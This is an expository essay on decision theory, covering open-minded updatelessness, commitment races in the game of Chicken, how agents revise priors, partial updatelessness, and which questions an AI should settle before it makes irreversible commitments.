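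An *unexploitable open-minded* agent also reconsiders, unless doing so would let an adversary profit from making it aware of something. In that case, it keeps to the policies it found acceptable before. Suppose Ann had bound herself to take the coast road and then learned that roads can flood, which she had never considered. If nobody profits from her change of plan, both open-minded versions of her take another road, while the closed-minded version still takes the flooded coast road. In the game of Chicken, an ordinary predictor would profit if she changed her policy, so the unexploitable version goes straight, like the closed-minded one.

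When crazy predictors have a probability of 30 percent, the three versions get the following payoffs.

| Version of Ann | Against an ordinary predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded | 1 | −10 | −2.3 |
| Unexploitable | 1 | −10 | −2.3 |
| Ex-ante-optimal | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The ex-ante-optimal version does badly against an ordinary predictor, which knows that if it goes straight, she will realise that crazy predictors exist and swerve. So the predictor goes straight and gets 1 instead of −1.

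No version can always be both optimal and unexploitable. When p is above 2/11, a policy of swerving gives Ann a higher expected payoff than a policy of going straight, but an ordinary predictor can exploit it by going straight. She can prevent that only by going straight herself.

*Open-minded updatelessness* favours the ex-ante-optimal version and concludes that the other open-minded version puts too much weight on avoiding exploitation. The figures support this. Compared with going straight, swerving loses Ann 2 against an ordinary predictor but saves her 9 against a crazy one. If the chance of a crazy predictor is 30 percent, swerving loses her 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 in expectation and saves her 0.3 × 9 = 2.7.

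Ann could reduce the conflict by randomising, provided the predictor can foresee the odds but not the result. Suppose she swerves with probability 0.8 when the predictor goes straight. An ordinary predictor would then swerve, because going straight gives it an expected 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, which is worse than the −1 from swerving. Ann gets 1 against ordinary predictors and an average of −2.8 against crazy ones. If the chance of facing a crazy predictor is 30 percent, her expected payoff is −0.14, compared with −1 from always swerving, and no ordinary predictor exploits her. As crazy predictors become more common, she needs to swerve more often, but ordinary predictors will go straight if she swerves more than 9/11 of the time. Once the chance of facing a crazy predictor exceeds 55 percent, always swerving is best, and the conflict returns.

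### Where the new prior comes from

Ann's choice depends on whether she puts the probability of a crazy predictor above or below 2/11, so she needs a way to assign that probability. One method is to give every hypothesis the same probability. With two types of predictor, each gets one half, and she swerves. But if she divides the ordinary type into five kinds, say by the colour of their cars, crazy predictors get only one sixth, which is below 2/11, and she goes straight, even though the colour of a car shouldn't affect whether she risks a crash.

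Another popular rule, called reverse Bayesianism, keeps the ratios between the probabilities of the old hypotheses unchanged when a new one is added. If Ann thought an ordinary predictor was three times as likely to be a person as a program, she would still think so after learning about crazy predictors. The rule doesn't determine how likely the new hypothesis is, which is what she needs to know. Several philosophers also reject it as a general rule because learning of a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. More realistically, she could think about how drivers acquire their habits and estimate how often that process would produce a driver that never swerves.

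One critic of the proposal thought Ann could avoid the whole problem by allowing from the start for the chance that all her specific hypotheses are wrong. A reply agreed that she should do this and that it may prevent some bad commitments, but it won't prevent all of them. If she gives such surprises a probability of 10 percent and assumes that each would lead to a crash, going straight is still worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1, which is better than −1. She therefore still binds herself, and she still has to decide what to do when she learns what the surprise is.

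### Making others aware on purpose

Kokotajlo objected that open-minded agents can still race to commit. If an agent revises its prior whenever it encounters a new kind of behaviour, others can behave strangely to change it. They might make a threat the agent has never imagined, expecting it to revise its prior and give in.

A defender of the proposal answered that the agent would have wanted to give in if it had known about such threats from the start, so others have an incentive to make it aware only of things it would have wanted to know. Kokotajlo didn't see why this was any better than ordinary exploitation, since an agent that gives in to every threat can say the same. But he thought it might be harder to change what an agent believes its prior should have been than to change its beliefs by giving it evidence. For instance, if the agent had already thought of a kind of threat, seeing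 one wouldn't change that prior at all.

The defender's answer assumes that the proportion of crazy predictors is fixed. But a driver that binds itself to go straight because it expects Ann to swerve is, from her point of view, a crazy predictor. Once she puts the probability of facing one above 2/11 and starts to swerve, more drivers have a reason to bind themselves, which raises the probability further. An agent that expected this might want to keep going straight to discourage others from binding themselves, even if that meant crashing into some who already had.

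An open-minded agent may therefore prefer to become closed-minded. According to *Open-minded updatelessness*, it would need at least one of three reasons. Staying open-minded might take too much computation. It might lead the agent to beliefs or preferences that it doesn't now endorse. Or others might treat the agent differently if it were closed-minded, for example because they find a fixed policy easier to simulate and so take it more seriously as a commitment.

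### Learning first and deciding later what to use

An agent might seem able to learn everything it can before deciding which facts to act on, since knowing a fact doesn't force anyone to use it.

Soto argues that this doesn't work. Suppose an agent in the game on a digit of pi calculates that the digit is even, then asks whether to ignore that result. If its answer depends on what it has learned, it will see that ignoring the result costs $100 and gains nothing, so it will refuse to pay. A predictor will foresee the refusal. If its answer doesn't depend on what it has learned, the agent is relying on its old prior, just as if it had chosen before calculating anything.

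Readers suggested letting an isolated part of the agent examine each fact and pass it on only if it is safe to use. But that part has to learn the fact to judge it. If its verdict depends on the fact, the agent's behaviour will too, and others can exploit this.

The agent therefore has to choose beforehand, but it doesn't have to treat all facts alike. With three facts, it could commit to ignoring any combination of them, including none or all, which makes eight possible commitments. With 20 facts, there are more than a million. Soto calls ignoring some facts but not others partial updatelessness. In practice, an agent can't list all the facts it might learn, so it needs a rule for sorting them as they turn up. A rule of ignoring any message that contains the word "dare" is easy to understand but crude. A rule that applies all the agent's intelligence to each message would sort them better,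 but the agent can't predict the results.

Soto sees open-minded choice as one way to manage this trade-off between learning and strategic advantage, but not to remove it. The agent still has to decide what counts as a new possibility, which reopens its plans, rather than ordinary evidence, which doesn't. A defender of open-minded choice replied that if the agent knows a specific reason why reopening its plans would be harmful, stopping can be the right choice under the theory itself. If it knows of no such reason, it would be arbitrary to assume that reopening them does more harm than good.

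Soto doesn't think the trade-off makes the problem hopeless. Agents may find that most thinking is safe and that thinking about only a few subjects gives others power over them. A researcher who writes as Diffractor has unpublished results suggesting that good updateless policies may not be very hard to compute, but these results depend on the assumption that there aren't too many facts an agent would be better off not learning.

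It is also uncertain which agents would do best in the long run. Soto compares committing firmly and early to betting heavily on one's prior. In a game of Chicken, a driver who always goes straight wins against drivers who give way but crashes into the rest, and a single crash may be ruinous. A driver who adapts avoids crashes but may lose a little every time, and over years those losses may also be ruinous. Soto thinks it is less than 50 percent likely that most superintelligent systems will settle on the same degree of updatelessness.

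### What to settle before an irreversible commitment

As a precaution, an agent could wait until it is wiser before doing anything it can't undo. DiGiovanni points out that the agent then needs to know what would count as becoming wiser. He imagines two copies of an AI, which shares its developers' values and is as capable as possible in every field where results can be checked, trying to decide how to deal with distant civilisations. One gives a very precise probability, the other asks why it trusts the principles behind that number, and neither can answer. They agree to follow an idealised version of their developers' views, until one asks what "idealised" means.

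DiGiovanni discusses questions that help define what a catastrophic mistake is but whose answers nobody can check against results, such as how to set priors, which decision theory to follow and when to trust an intuition. He thinks people can't leave all of these questions to future AI systems, because the first systems people rely on will need reasonable attitudes to them, and those attitudes will shape the successors those systems build. An AI can perform well wherever others can check its work and still approach these questions in a way its developers would reject.

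Suppose an AI commits itself to do whatever the wisest version of its original self would have wanted. It defines that version precisely, as one with its present hypotheses, principles for setting priors and view of what the world is made of. Later, it decides that thinking in terms of priors was a mistake. It is still bound to consult a self that thinks that way, although it never meant to commit to that.

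The open-minded agent of the 2023 proposal also has this problem. It can revise its prior when it thinks of new hypotheses or better principles for setting priors, but not if it comes to reject the use of priors altogether. DiGiovanni credits Jesse Clifton with a broader version, in which the agent accepts any refinement that a maximally wise version of itself would endorse. He calls this "really open-minded updatelessness" and admits that nobody knows how to specify it well, especially for agents with limited time to think.

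Before binding itself irreversibly, an agent should at least decide which kinds of discovery will allow it to reconsider. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, Alice is worried about conflict with Bob and commits to accept any offer above 20 percent of what they have to share. If the total is $10, Bob can offer her $2.01. She had not thought of Yudkowsky's policy of accepting unfair offers only some of the time, which she would have preferred. A clause letting her reconsider if she learned of a better bargaining policy would have helped her, but if it had let her reconsider whenever she disliked the result, Bob would have had no reason to take her commitment seriously.

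She also has to decide which changes of mind count as progress. If Bob can talk her into a new view of fairness, a clause that defers to her later opinions gives him control over what she does. DiGiovanni lists as an open question how to distinguish genuine reflection from manipulation and aimless drift.

Commitments that refer to what someone would have done need similar care. Under a safe Pareto improvement, an agent agrees to make the same demands it would have made if the other side had refused to take part. Two agents may each believe they are honouring this condition but disagree about what it requires, because they disagree about how to work out what would have happened. One may then refuse an arrangement that would have spared them both a conflict.

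An agent in a commitment race can't wait until it has answered all these questions. DiGiovanni suggests looking for the simplest specification that would be good enough to lock in, given the drawbacks of refining it further, but he doesn't know how an agent could tell that it had found one. Soto thinks people could help in the meantime. If they saw a young AI system about to make a naive commitment, they could first teach it things they already have good reason to think are safe to learn, such as how safe Pareto improvements work.
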